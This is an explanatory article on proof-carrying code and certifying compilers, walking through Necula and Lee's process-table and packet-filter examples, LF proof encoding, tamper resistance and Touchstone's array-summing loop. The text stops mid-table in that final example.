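# Proof-carrying code and certifying compilers: checking software from untrusted producers

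## Judging a program by evidence rather than by its author

Proof-carrying code is machine code that arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the rules of the computer that will run it. The receiving computer checks the proof with a small program and, if the proof holds, runs the code regardless of who wrote it. Necula and Lee (1996) introduced the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. Certifying compilers, typed assembly language and translation validation apply the same idea to compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. Software still rarely ships with general safety proofs, but AI systems have begun to write proofs as well as programs, which reopens the question of what a proof can establish about code from an untrusted source.

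### A small program from a stranger

One of Necula and Lee's examples is small enough to follow by hand. An operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory and hardware for all the others, keeps a table with one entry per user process. Each entry has two 64-bit words, a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry, but it may never change the tag, and it may overwrite the data word only if the tag is not zero. To use its entry, the process gives the kernel a few machine instructions, and the kernel runs them with the address of the entry in a register. The sample program's seven instructions load the data word and the tag, add one to the data, and store the result unless the tag is zero.

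Those seven instructions run with the kernel's privileges. A wrong address in the store instruction could overwrite another user's entry or the kernel's record of permissions.

The user is the *code producer*, whoever supplies a program and the evidence about it, and the kernel is the *code consumer*, the system that must decide whether to run the program. The consumer's designer writes a *safety policy*, a formal statement of what a program may do. The policy for the table has four parts: the code accesses only its own entry, it does not change the tag, it writes the data word only when the tag is non-zero, and it preserves the registers that the kernel needs when it resumes. A safety policy is a narrow kind of *specification*, which is any formal statement of what a program should do. A program that subtracted one instead of adding it, or did nothing, would still satisfy the table's policy.

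### One bad run, or an argument about all runs

Suppose the producer leaves out the branch that skips the store, so the program writes the data word whatever the tag is. Anyone can confirm the flaw by setting the tag to zero, running the program on a simulated processor that checks every memory access, and observing the forbidden store. It doesn't matter who found the flaw or how.

A few tests cannot confirm that the original program is safe. The tag and the data word alone can take 2<sup>128</sup> combinations of values, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and a test campaign reaches only a tiny fraction of them. Random tests are especially weak against a hostile producer, who can write a program that misbehaves only when the data word equals one chosen 64-bit number. A random test hits that number with probability 1 in 2<sup>64</sup>.

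An argument can cover all 2<sup>128</sup> combinations at once. The two loads read only the process's own entry, which the policy allows. The branch skips the store if the tag is zero, so the program writes the data word only when the tag is nonzero, the only case in which the policy allows it. No instruction writes to a register whose value the kernel needs afterward.

A program has a flaw if *there exists* a permitted starting state from which a run breaks the policy, so a single example proves the flaw. It is safe if, *for every* permitted starting state, no run breaks the policy. A *formal proof* of such a claim is an argument in which each step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms by one of a fixed list of rules.

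### Why the consumer cannot do all the work

The kernel could do this reasoning itself for seven instructions without a loop. It could not do it for every program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. Take any program that touches only its own scratch memory, and add at its end a store to a forbidden address. The longer program breaks the policy exactly when the original one stops, so an algorithm that decided safety for all programs would also decide stopping, which Turing ruled out. (His theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states and an exhaustive search would end in principle, but a single kilobyte of scratch memory already has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible contents.)

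An automatic analysis must run forever on some programs, accept some unsafe ones, or reject some safe ones. A kernel needs an analysis that always finishes and has *soundness*, the property of never accepting a false claim, so the analysis must reject safe programs that it cannot prove safe. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reaches the same conclusion about programs that compare compiled code with its source. Whether the two match is undecidable in general, so a comparison program has to answer "no" whenever it cannot establish a match.

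The producer is often better placed to show that a program is safe, because whoever wrote it usually had a reason to think so. For example, a loop that reads an array may be safe because its counter never reaches the array's length. That fact is a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Given the invariant, a checker needs to confirm only that it holds on entry, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it ensures every memory access in the loop is legal. Necula and Lee's system could not guess invariants, so they wrote them by hand for a looping routine that computes network checksums. They called finding invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs for assembly code in general.

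The producer can also change the program, which a consumer that only inspects it would not normally do. When a proof is hard to find, the producer can add a run-time test, such as comparing an index with an array's length. The changed program is easier to prove safe but runs somewhat slower.

Shipping proofs with programs does not remove Turing's limit. A search through starting states and execution steps will eventually find a bad run of any unsafe program. If some sound list of proof rules contained a proof for every safe program, a second search, through all possible proofs, would eventually find that proof. Running the two searches side by side would then decide safety for every program, which is impossible. Any fixed list of sound rules therefore leaves some safe programs without a proof, and the consumer rejects those too. In practice, Necula and Lee met a more ordinary difficulty,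 which was that finding a proof takes work even when one exists.

### Finding a proof and checking one

One rule of logic allows a proof to conclude "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". In the table example, P is "the tag is not zero" and Q is "the program may write the data word". To check a step that uses this rule, a program looks up the two earlier lines and compares them with the pattern. The check doesn't depend on why the producer wanted Q. A *proof checker* is a program that checks every step of a given proof in this way, without having to search for a proof itself.

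To find the proof, a person or program has to choose which rules to apply, to which facts, and in which order, and most choices don't lead to a proof. In Necula and Lee's main experiment, on packet filters (small routines that select network packets for an application), generating a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, more than a thousand times as long as checking it, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The generation times understate the work of finding proofs because they cover only the cases in which the generator needed no help. In other cases, a programmer had to add facts of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also greater than or equal to zero. The checker was about five pages of C code, which Necula and Lee argued was short enough for a programmer who distrusted it to write another.

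Checking is fast relative to the length of the proof, but Necula and Lee warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with program size, especially in long runs of conditional branches. None of their own examples did so. Another advantage of this division of labour, as Necula explained in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), is that the producer does the hard part only once, away from the consumer, however often the program later runs.

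Two families of tools help with the search. *SAT solvers* take a formula over true-or-false variables and look for values that make it true, or report that none exist. *SMT solvers* do the same for formulas that also involve things like integers, arrays and machine words. An engineer can ask such a solver for a starting state from which a program breaks its policy. If the solver finds one, that is a bad run, and anyone can replay it. If it reports that none exists, it has made a claim about all runs, and a bug in the solver could make the claim false, so a careful consumer wants a proof from the solver too. *Proof assistants* such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are software for writing formal proofs, usually with a person directing the argument and a small kernel checking the result. (This kernel has nothing to do with an operating system's.)

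A formal proof is one form of *certificate*, which is any evidence shipped with a result that lets a simple program check the result. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8051 is not prime. Finding them takes some trial and error, but checking them takes one multiplication. Certificates for programs range from light to heavy. In a textbook chapter that shares its title with the 1997 paper, Necula places the type declarations in Java's portable machine code at the light end. These declarations specify what kind of value each piece of data is. At the heavy end, the producer supplies proofs so detailed that the consumer's checker can be very small.

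According to the chapter, the consumer must check that the evidence, whatever its form, follows the agreed rules, concerns the policy the consumer wants to enforce, and matches the actual code. A valid proof about a different program or a weaker policy does not show that the code meets the consumer's policy.

The *trusted computing base* consists of the parts whose failure would make the guarantee false. In Necula's 1997 account, its two parts on the consumer's side are the implementation of the simple checking procedure and the soundness of the safety policy. It excludes the producer, the producer's compiler and the program that searched for the proof. An error in any of these can lead the consumer to reject a program, but not to accept an unsafe one.

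### What consumers usually do instead

Most systems decide whether to trust a program without a proof from its producer. The most common method is the digital signature, a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make. It shows that the program came from that holder and that nobody has altered it since. Necula and Lee conceded that checking a signature would probably be faster than checking a proof. But a producer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one, and Necula adds that even trusted people, and the compilers they write, make errors and sometimes act maliciously. In the table example, the kernel could use a signature to identify who was responsible for a corrupted entry.

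The consumer can check a program's behaviour by running it in an interpreter, another program that carries out one instruction at a time and refuses the illegal ones. The BSD Packet Filter, the standard of comparison in 1996, worked this way and stopped any filter that tried to read outside its packet. But Necula and Lee found that on a DEC Alpha workstation it was about ten times slower than their own filters, which ran directly on the processor.

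*Software fault isolation* keeps the native code but edits it. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues observed that giving each distrusted module its own address space is too slow when modules call one another often. They instead loaded the module into its own region of a shared address space and modified its machine code so that it could not write outside that region. Necula and Lee put the slowdown at up to 20 percent when reads need checking as well as writes, and their unedited filters ran about 25 percent faster than edited versions. They considered the narrow guarantee a worse fault, because a boundary around a region of memory cannot express the rule that the data word is writable only when the tag is non-zero.

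Safe programming languages move the checks into the compiler and the language's rules. SPIN, an experimental operating system of the 1990s, accepted kernel extensions written in the safe part of Modula-3 and compiled by a trusted compiler. The consumer depends on that compiler, and producers have to write in its language. The language's types also limit the facts available to the compiler. Every Ethernet packet has at least 64 bytes, but Modula-3 programmers could not tell the compiler this, so the compiled filters kept running array-bounds checks that could never fail. According to Necula and Lee, Java's portable machine code had the same weakness and could not express the table's policy either.

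### Proving the compiler once, or checking every output

Much machine code comes from compilers, so one might hope to prove a compiler correct instead of checking each program it produces. A compiler with such a proof is called a *verified compiler*. Leroy requires that whenever the compiler produces output from a source program, the output behaves as the source program allows. His example, CompCert, translates a large subset of C into PowerPC code, and he used the Coq proof assistant both to program most of it and to prove it correct. The definition forbids only wrong output, so a compiler that reported an error on every input would count as verified but be useless.

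The other approach is to leave the compiler unproved and check its output on each run. *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides from the Hasp Project, explains that the compiler can then be more or less a black box, but compilation stops if the check fails, and one has to hope that this seldom happens. According to the slides, the gain is clearest where checking an output is easier than generating it. Register allocation, which assigns a program's many variables to a processor's few registers, is a good example. Finding a good assignment can take a clever algorithm, but the checker only has to confirm that no two variables share a register while the program still needs both. Leroy shows that the two approaches can be combined, since an unproved compiler followed by a checker with a correctness proof meets the definition of a verified compiler. The CompCert project used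 this combination for some of its optimisations.

A proof about a compiler helps a kernel judge an untrusted program only if the machine code came from that compiler. The kernel must therefore either compile the source itself or trust a claim about the code's origin, which again means relying on a signature. Comparing the output with the source requires the source, which the producer may not want to share. A *certifying compiler* emits each output with evidence that it is safe, and the kernel can check that evidence against the machine code alone.

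## Proof-carrying code, step by step

In Necula and Lee's 1996 system, each program comes with a proof of a single logical formula. The kernel computes that formula itself from the machine code it receives, so the producer cannot substitute one that is easier to prove.

### What the kernel's designer writes

The designer publishes the three-part safety policy in advance. The *verification-condition generator* turns a program into a *verification condition*, a logical formula whose proof implies that the program is safe. The *proof rules* are the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use. The *precondition* is a formula about the registers and memory when the kernel calls the program. As with a calling convention, the kernel makes the precondition true before every call, and the producer may assume it. A designer can add a *postcondition*, which must hold when the program returns. The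 process-table example from the previous section needs no such condition, so its postcondition is "true".

Necula and Lee began with an *abstract machine*, a mathematical model of the processor, because it gives the word "safe" an exact meaning, though they thought an experienced designer could write the generator directly. Their model covers a small part of the instruction set of the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor. The machine's state is a program counter, eleven registers named r0 to r10, and a pseudo-register rm that stands for all of memory. The expression sel(rm, a) is the word at address a, and upd(rm, a, v) is the memory that results from storing v at address a. The symbols ⊕ and ⊖ are addition and subtraction modulo 2<sup>64</sup>, which is how the hardware computes them.

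The abstract machine differs from a real Alpha in how it handles loads and stores. It loads from address a only if rd(a) holds, meaning that a is a multiple of eight and the program may read the word there. It stores to a only if wr(a) holds, the corresponding condition for writing. If the condition fails, the machine has no next step, so it blocks. A program is safe if it never blocks. A real Alpha makes no such checks. But if a proof shows that every check would succeed, the two machines behave identically, and the kernel can run the code on the real one at full speed.

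The model leaves out the pipeline, caches, timing and interrupts. Necula and Lee argued that a complete description of the processor would be extremely complex and probably hard to trust. The model also leaves out the registers that the kernel needs intact when it resumes. Programs in this instruction set cannot name those registers, so that part of the table's policy holds without proof.

The precondition has to express the rest of the policy. The kernel calls the program with the address of the process's table entry in r0. The tag is at that address and the data word is eight bytes further on. With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the precondition is:

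r0 mod 2<sup>64</sup> = r0 ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))

That is, r0 holds a valid 64-bit value, the program may read both words, and it may write the data word if the tag is not zero. The formula contains no prohibitions, but it still rules out writing the tag or reading any address outside the entry, because a producer cannot use it to prove that those accesses are allowed.

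### From instructions to a formula

The generator has one rule for each kind of instruction. Each rule takes the condition that must hold after the instruction and computes the condition that must hold before it. In the table below, Q is the condition for the next instruction, and Q[d ← e] is Q with every d replaced by e.

| Instruction | What the abstract machine does | Condition before the instruction |
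|---|---|---|
| Add n to register s, result in d | d becomes s ⊕ n | Q[d ← s ⊕ n] |
| Load d from address s ⊕ n | blocks unless rd(s ⊕ n); d becomes sel(rm, s ⊕ n) | rd(s ⊕ n) ∧ Q[d ← sel(rm, s ⊕ n)] |
| Store s at address d ⊕ n | blocks unless wr(d ⊕ n); rm becomes upd(rm, d ⊕ n, s) | wr(d ⊕ n) ∧ Q[rm ← upd(rm, d ⊕ n, s)] |
| Branch to L if s is zero | goes to L or to the next instruction | (s = 0 ⇒ condition at L) ∧ (s ≠ 0 ⇒ Q) |
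| Return | stops | the postcondition |

If r1 must be a readable address after an instruction that sets r1 to r0 ⊕ 8, then r0 ⊕ 8 must be a readable address before that instruction. This substitution technique goes back to Robert Floyd's work in the 1960s on proving programs correct. It suits machine code because the only program structure it relies on is the order in which instructions can run.

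If every branch goes forward, the generator can work from the last instruction back to the first in one pass. The results for the sample process table program are shown below. The conditions in the right-hand column are easiest to read from the bottom up, and they leave out parts that are trivially true.

| Line | Instruction | Effect | Condition before the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | r1 = address of the data word | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)) |
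| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | r0 = data word | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 3 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | r2 = tag | rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add one to the data | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | skip to line 7 if the tag is zero | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | store the data word | wr(r1) |
| 7 | RET (label L1) | return | true |

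Line 6 stores to the address in r1, so that address must be writable. Line 5 reaches the store only if r2 is not zero, so the condition becomes "if r2 is not zero, the address in r1 must be writable." Line 4 changes r0, which the condition does not mention, so the condition stays the same. Line 3 loads the tag into r2, so the contents of the tag's memory location replace r2 in the condition, and that location must also be readable. By line 1, every address in the condition is expressed in terms of r0's value when the kernel called the program.

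Finally, the generator forms one closed formula, which Necula and Lee call the *safety predicate*: for all register values and memory contents, the precondition implies the condition at line 1.

Necula and Lee deliberately made the program slightly awkward. It loads the data word and adds to it before checking whether it may store the result, because this order suits the Alpha's pipeline. It also overwrites r0, which held the tag's address, so it must read the tag from eight bytes before the address in r1. Compilers and assembly programmers often reorder instructions and reassign registers like this. The substitutions cancel out these changes, and Necula and Lee expected such changes generally not to affect the safety predicate or its proof.

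### Proving that the write is allowed

The producer now has to derive the condition at line 1 from the precondition. The precondition already contains one part of that condition, rd(r0 ⊕ 8), in exactly the same form.

The proof of rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) uses the published rule that e₁ ⊕ e₂ ⊖ e₂ = e₁ if e₁ mod 2<sup>64</sup> = e₁. The precondition guarantees that r0 meets this condition, so the proof can replace r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 with r0. The precondition also includes rd(r0).

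The proof must still establish the implication about the store. It first assumes that sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0. By the same equation, sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0, so the tag is not zero. The precondition contains the implication "if sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0 then wr(r0 ⊕ 8)", so wr(r0 ⊕ 8) follows by the rule that derives Q from "P implies Q" and P. The proof then drops the assumption and concludes that if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. Necula and Lee's small theorem prover generated the proof automatically, and their checker confirmed it in 1.4 milliseconds.

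The flawed example from the previous section, which lacks the branch, fails here. If a producer deletes line 5, the store's requirement, wr(r0 ⊕ 8), appears in the safety predicate without a condition, but the precondition guarantees it only when the tag is non-zero. The predicate is therefore false, and sound rules cannot prove it.

### Why a proof of the formula is enough

Necula and Lee state the guarantee as a theorem. If a program's safety predicate can be proved from the rules and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then in every state it reaches, either it is at a return instruction and the postcondition holds, or the machine can take another step.

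Necula's 1997 paper gives a proof for a similar machine that has loads but no stores. It shows that if the current state satisfies the condition for the current instruction, the machine can take a step, and the new state satisfies the condition for the next instruction. For a load, the condition has two parts. The first is the same check that the abstract machine makes, so the machine does not block. The second is the next instruction's condition with the loaded value substituted in, so that condition holds after the load. Repeating the argument covers a run of any length.

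The theorem allows a program to run forever. A policy that permits only forward branches rules that out, since each instruction can then run at most once.

### Proofs as typed expressions

A kernel needs a proof that a program can check, so Necula and Lee encoded their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, a small typed language that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin designed for describing logics. In a typed language, each expression has a type, and a simple program can check that expressions are combined correctly, much as a compiler rejects an attempt to add a number to a list. For every formula P, LF has a type "pf P", and an expression of that type is a proof of P.

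Each proof rule becomes a constant with a type of its own. The rule for "and", as Necula gives it in his textbook chapter, is:

andi : Πp:o. Πr:o. pf p → pf r → pf (and p r)

Here o is the type of formulas and Π means "for any". Given two formulas p and r, a proof of p and a proof of r, andi produces a proof of "p and r". If a producer supplies a proof of something else in place of the proof of p, the expression has no type and the checker rejects it. For fixed p and r, the rule that derives r from "p implies r" and p has the type pf (impl p r) → pf p → pf r.

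Temporary assumptions need more care. The proof about the store assumed that the tag was not zero, used that assumption, and then dropped it. A dishonest producer might try to use such an assumption elsewhere in the proof. In LF, a proof of "p implies r" contains a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of r. The assumption is the function's parameter, which has no meaning outside the function, so the ordinary scope rules for variables prevent its use elsewhere.

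With this encoding, checking a proof amounts to type checking. The checker goes through the expression once, looks up the type of each constant and compares types. It takes the list of constants, which LF calls a *signature*, as input, so one checker can serve many policies. Necula used the same implementation for the packet filters and for a quite different policy about ML programs, changing only the signature.

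He also proved that the encoding is faithful. LF expressions in a standard form correspond one-to-one with proofs in the logic, so an expression with the right type always represents a proof. For the implementation, he defined a fragment of LF with simpler rules. In full LF, deciding whether two types are equivalent can take exponential time in the worst case. The fragment replaces this step with a simple calculation at the one point where proofs need it.

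The producer ships a file that contains the native code, ready for the kernel to load, then a table of the proof rules, then the proof in a compact binary form. The file for the process-table program is 340 bytes long, including 45 bytes of native code. In the packet filters, the proof was about three times as long as the code.

### What tampering can achieve

When a binary arrives, the kernel extracts the code, computes the safety predicate from it, and checks that the enclosed expression has the type "pf" applied to exactly that predicate. A file altered in transit must pass the same check.

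Suppose an attacker changes line 6 of the table program so that it stores eight bytes earlier, over the tag. The kernel itself computes the new predicate, which contains wr(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) instead of wr(r0 ⊕ 8). The old proof has the wrong type for this predicate, so the kernel rejects the file. The attacker cannot write a new proof either, because nothing in the precondition makes the tag writable.

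If the attacker instead changes line 4 to add two, the old proof still fits because the constant in line 4 never enters the safety predicate. The kernel then runs a program that its producer did not write, but that still obeys the policy. When Necula and Lee call proof-carrying code tamper-proof, they mean that any change is either detectable or harmless by the consumer's policy. This does not protect the user from a change that makes the counter go up in twos. That would also require a signature or a policy that covers the result.

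An attacker gains nothing by altering the proof. If the altered proof is ill-typed or proves a different formula, the checker rejects it. If it is still a valid proof of the right formula, the code is safe.

### The packet filters

Necula and Lee used the process table as an illustration, but for their main experiment they wrote four packet filters in Alpha assembly language, the human-readable form of the Alpha processor's machine code. A kernel runs a filter on every packet that arrives from the network, so filters need to be fast. To make the comparison fair, they copied the safety rules of the BSD Packet Filter (BPF). A filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may branch only forward, and may not disturb the kernel's registers. The precondition gives the packet's address and its length, which is at least 64 bytes, and states that the scratch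 area does not overlap the packet. If they overlapped, a write to the scratch area could invalidate what a proof had established about the packet.

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Binary size (bytes) | Validation time (ms) | Memory for validation (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
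| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

Validation came to between 50 and 100 microseconds per instruction.

Filter 4 is an example of hand-tuned code that could still be proved safe. The length of the IP header, stored in four bits of the packet, determines the position of the port number. A direct calculation isolates those bits, multiplies by four and adds 16. Necula and Lee's version loads 64 bits at once, shifts them right by 46 places, keeps the bits selected by the mask 60, and adds 16, which gives the same answer in fewer operations. The result can be as large as 76, but a packet may be only 64 bytes long, so the precondition alone cannot justify a read at that offset. The filter must first compare the offset with the packet's length, which a correct filter has to do anyway because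 a packet too short to contain the port number cannot match. Necula and Lee did not have to add a test to any of their examples purely to complete a proof.

They timed the filters on a 175 MHz DEC Alpha workstation, using a recorded trace of 200,000 packets from a busy Ethernet at Carnegie Mellon University. The proof-carrying filters took the least time per packet in every case. They ran ten times as fast as BPF's interpreter and 25 percent faster than filters using software fault isolation, and Necula's 1997 paper reports that they were about twice as fast as filters written in the safe subset of Modula-3.

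The comparisons measure different things. The fault-isolation filters were the same hand-written assembly with checks added, so the 25 percent difference comes almost entirely from run-time checking. The gap with Modula-3 also includes the difference between careful hand-written assembly and the output of a compiler of the time, and most of the gap with BPF comes from interpretation. The fault-isolation filters also enforced a looser rule that let them read anywhere in the 2,048-byte segment containing the packet, even past the packet's end, so on some packets they would behave differently from the other filters.

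Checking a proof takes longer than the start-up work of any of the alternatives, so a proof-carrying filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. For Filter 4, that took 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second when the trace was recorded, so these counts correspond to roughly one second, ten seconds and half a minute of traffic.

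Necula and Lee also attached proofs to the fault-isolation versions, after changing the precondition to allow reads anywhere in the segment. These proofs were about as large and as quick to check as the others. Software fault isolation normally needs its own validator to confirm that the inserted checks are in place. A validator that accepted optimised checks would have to repeat the optimiser's analysis, and none existed in 1996. With proofs attached, the general-purpose checker does the validator's job. Kernels later took a different approach. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes how extension mechanisms such as eBPF rely on a verifier inside the kernel that analyses the code itself.

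### Small programs and new axioms

The longest program in the 1996 paper has 47 instructions. Necula and Lee wrote all of them by hand, and none of the four filters has a loop. The paper's only example with a loop, the network checksum routine with the hand-written invariant, has 39 instructions. It ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the kernel, and its 1,610-byte binary took 3.6 milliseconds to validate. These are good results for small, performance-critical routines but weak evidence about ordinary software.

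The properties were narrow too, since the filter policy covers only memory safety and termination. Necula and Lee sketched a richer policy for the process table, in which the tag becomes a lock that the program must acquire before it writes and release before it returns, but they did not try it. Two years later, *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula and Lee, 1998) extended the method to policies that limit resource use and govern access to data.

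The programmer sometimes had to give the prover, which its developers called a toy, facts of arithmetic. Each of these facts is a new axiom, and the kernel's checker accepts a proof that uses one only if the axiom is among the kernel's published rules. The checker confirms that a proof follows the rules but does not check whether the rules are true, so the kernel's designer must make sure that every axiom is true, including those that a producer suggests. In the experiments, the same two people were producer and consumer, so they could add a rule whenever they wanted one.

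A plausible mistake in a proof rule would make the system unsafe. For example, the rule e₁ ⊕ e₂ ⊖ e₂ = e₁ is false without its proviso, although the corresponding rule holds for ordinary addition and subtraction. If e₁ = 2<sup>64</sup> and e₂ = 0, arithmetic modulo 2<sup>64</sup> makes the left side 0, so the rule would prove that 0 = 2<sup>64</sup>. A producer could derive any formula from this false equation, including the safety predicate of a program that overwrites the kernel.

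Necula's textbook chapter explains how to justify a rule. The designer first defines what each formula means, independently of the rules, and then proves for each rule that whenever the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The early experiments were less systematic. Necula admitted in 1997 that he had chosen the axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as needed, and he expected that wide use would require consumers to agree on a common logic. The 1996 paper suggested that a producer could propose its own policy, which the consumer would accept after establishing that it implied some basic notion of safety. Necula's later paper explains that this was hard to do in LF because no known algorithm could confirm that a signature amounted to a proof of such a claim.

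### Foreign code inside ML programs

The 1997 paper applied the method to a different kind of consumer, the run-time system of a programming language. Standard ML is type-safe, so a program that passes its type checker cannot use an integer as an address. But ML programmers often call routines written in C or assembly language, and one such routine can corrupt the memory that all the ML code depends on. Necula wrote a safety policy for routines linked to code from TIL, a Standard ML compiler.

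His example adds up a list whose elements are either single integers or pairs of integers. The policy describes how TIL lays out such data. An integer is a plain machine word, and a pair is the address of two consecutive words. A list element, which can be either kind, is the address of a two-word record that holds a marker for the kind in one word and the value in the other. An empty list is the number 0, and any other list is the address of a cell containing an element and the rest of the list. The policy turns these conventions into proof rules about types. For example, if a value e is a nonzero list of elements of type τ, one rule allows a proof to conclude that e is a readable address, that the word there has type τ, and that the next word is readable and holds another list of the same kind.

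The precondition is that a particular register holds a list of this type, and the postcondition is that the result is an integer. Necula wrote the routine in optimised Alpha assembly, with a loop. To handle loops, his generator treats an invariant as a kind of instruction. When the generator reaches an invariant as it works backwards through the code, it uses the invariant as the condition for the code before it. It also requires a separate proof that the invariant implies the condition for the code after it. The consumer doesn't have to trust the invariant, which the producer supplies, because a wrong one leaves some part of the formula without a proof.

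In the summing routine, the invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer, the total so far. At the top of the loop, the code tests whether the list is zero and leaves the loop if so. After the test, the proof can use the fact that the list is not zero, and the rule for lists then shows that loading the head and the tail is legal. If the programmer forgot the test, the rule would not apply and the proof would fail at the first load. The program would fail at the end of the list, where it would try to read from address 0.

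The example uses a simplified policy that covers reading existing data but not building new lists or pairs, and that ignores what ML requires when an addition overflows. Finding a strong enough invariant was easier than in the checksum routine because, for a policy about types, Necula could simply list the type of every register whose value the program still needs. He doubted that proving programs correct one by one would scale to realistic sizes, and thought it more promising to have a compiler build the safety proof as it translated the program.

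## Compilers that produce the proof themselves

A year after Necula suggested that a compiler could build the safety proof while translating a program, *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) described a working example called Touchstone. The compiler translates a type-safe subset of C into DEC Alpha assembly language and proves the result safe without help from a programmer.

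It is easier for a compiler of a type-safe language to prove its output safe than for someone who has only the machine code, because the rules of the language already ensure that a source program never uses an integer as an address or reads past the end of an array. An optimising compiler then changes the program a good deal, but it needs a reason for each change. For example, it may drop a run-time test only after working out that the test always succeeds. An ordinary compiler discards that reasoning when it finishes, whereas Touchstone writes the conclusions into its output, and a separate program turns them into a proof.

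### Compiler, annotations, generator, prover, checker

Touchstone's source language looks like C, but every array access includes a bounds check, which tests that the index is at least zero and less than the array's length. It omits casts, pointer arithmetic and explicit freeing of memory, which are unsafe in general, and relies on a garbage collector to reclaim memory. The 1998 version also lacked floating-point numbers, function pointers and recursive data structures such as linked lists.

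The compiler emits assembly code with two kinds of extra information. For each function, a *typing specification* gives the types of the arguments and the result as a precondition and a postcondition. For each loop, an annotation gives a loop invariant and lists the registers that the loop changes. The invariant consists mostly of the types of the registers whose values the program still needs. The compiler already has this information because it knows the type of every source variable and which register it chose for each one.

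A verification-condition generator, a prover and a proof checker then process each function much as in the 1996 system. Necula and Lee call these three parts the certifier. If the prover fails, the output shows where the code may break the type rules.

The guarantee again depends only on the generator and the checker. Necula and Lee took both unchanged from their system for proof-carrying code, so a code consumer can treat Touchstone's output like any other proof-carrying program.

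This generator works forwards through the code, unlike the backward pass in the process-table example. For each register it keeps an expression describing its contents, and at a branch it follows both paths. At a function call it emits the called function's precondition as something to prove, then assumes the postcondition and treats the temporary registers as unknown, since the called function may have overwritten them. It requires every backward branch to lead to an invariant, so it goes through each loop body only once.

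### Summing an array without bounds checks

Necula and Lee illustrate the process with a function that sums an array of integers. The source code sets a total s and an index i to zero and, while i is less than the length of the array a, adds a[i] to s and increments i. The compiled version keeps the array's address in register a0, its length in a1, the index in t0 and the total in v0.

| Line | Instruction or annotation | Meaning |
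|---|---|---|
| 1 | v0 = 0 | s = 0 |
| 2 | t0 = 0 | i = 0 |
| 3 | invariant: v0 : int ∧ t0 ≥ 0; the loop changes t0, t1, v0 | top of the loop |
| 4 | t1 = t0 − a1 | i minus the length |
| 5 | if t1 ≥ 0, go to line 11 | leave the loop at the end of the array |
| 6 | t1 = a0 + 4 × t0 | address of a[i] |
| 7 | t0 = t0 + 1 | add one to i |
| 8 | t1 = word at address t1 | load a[i] |
| 9 | v0 = t1 + v0 | add it to s |
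| 10 | go to line 3 | |
| 11 | return | the result is in v0 |

The source language requires tests before each read that i ≥ 0 and that i is less than the length. The compiler has removed both. The loop's exit test on lines 4 and 5 makes the upper-bound test redundant, and no instruction tests the lower bound.

The typing specification gives the precondition a0 : array(int, a1) ∧ a1 ≥ 1, meaning that a0 is the address of an array of a1 integers and that the array has at least one element. The postcondition is v0 : int.

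When the generator first reaches line 3, it requires a proof that the invariant holds with the current values, both zero. It then replaces t0, t1 and v0 with new variables that could have any value, assumes the invariant holds for them, and goes through the body as an arbitrary pass of the loop. When it returns to line 3, it requires a proof of the invariant for the updated values. It also checks that the body changed only the listed registers. Since a0 and a1 are not on the list, the facts about them in the precondition still hold inside the loop.

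The resulting safety predicate requires proofs of the following conditions, where sel(rm, a) again stands for the word in memory at address a.

| Where the condition arises | What the proof must show | Facts available besides the precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the loop | 0 : int ∧ 0 ≥ 0 | none needed |
| Leaving the loop | v0 : int | the invariant, t0 − a1 ≥ 0 |
| Reading a[i] | a0 + 4 × t0 is safe to read | the invariant, t0 − a1 < 0 |
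| Completing a pass | t0 + 1 ≥ 0 | the invariant, t0 − a1 < 0 |
| Completing a pass | v0 + sel(rm, a0 + 4 × t0) : int | the invariant, t0 − a1 < 0 |

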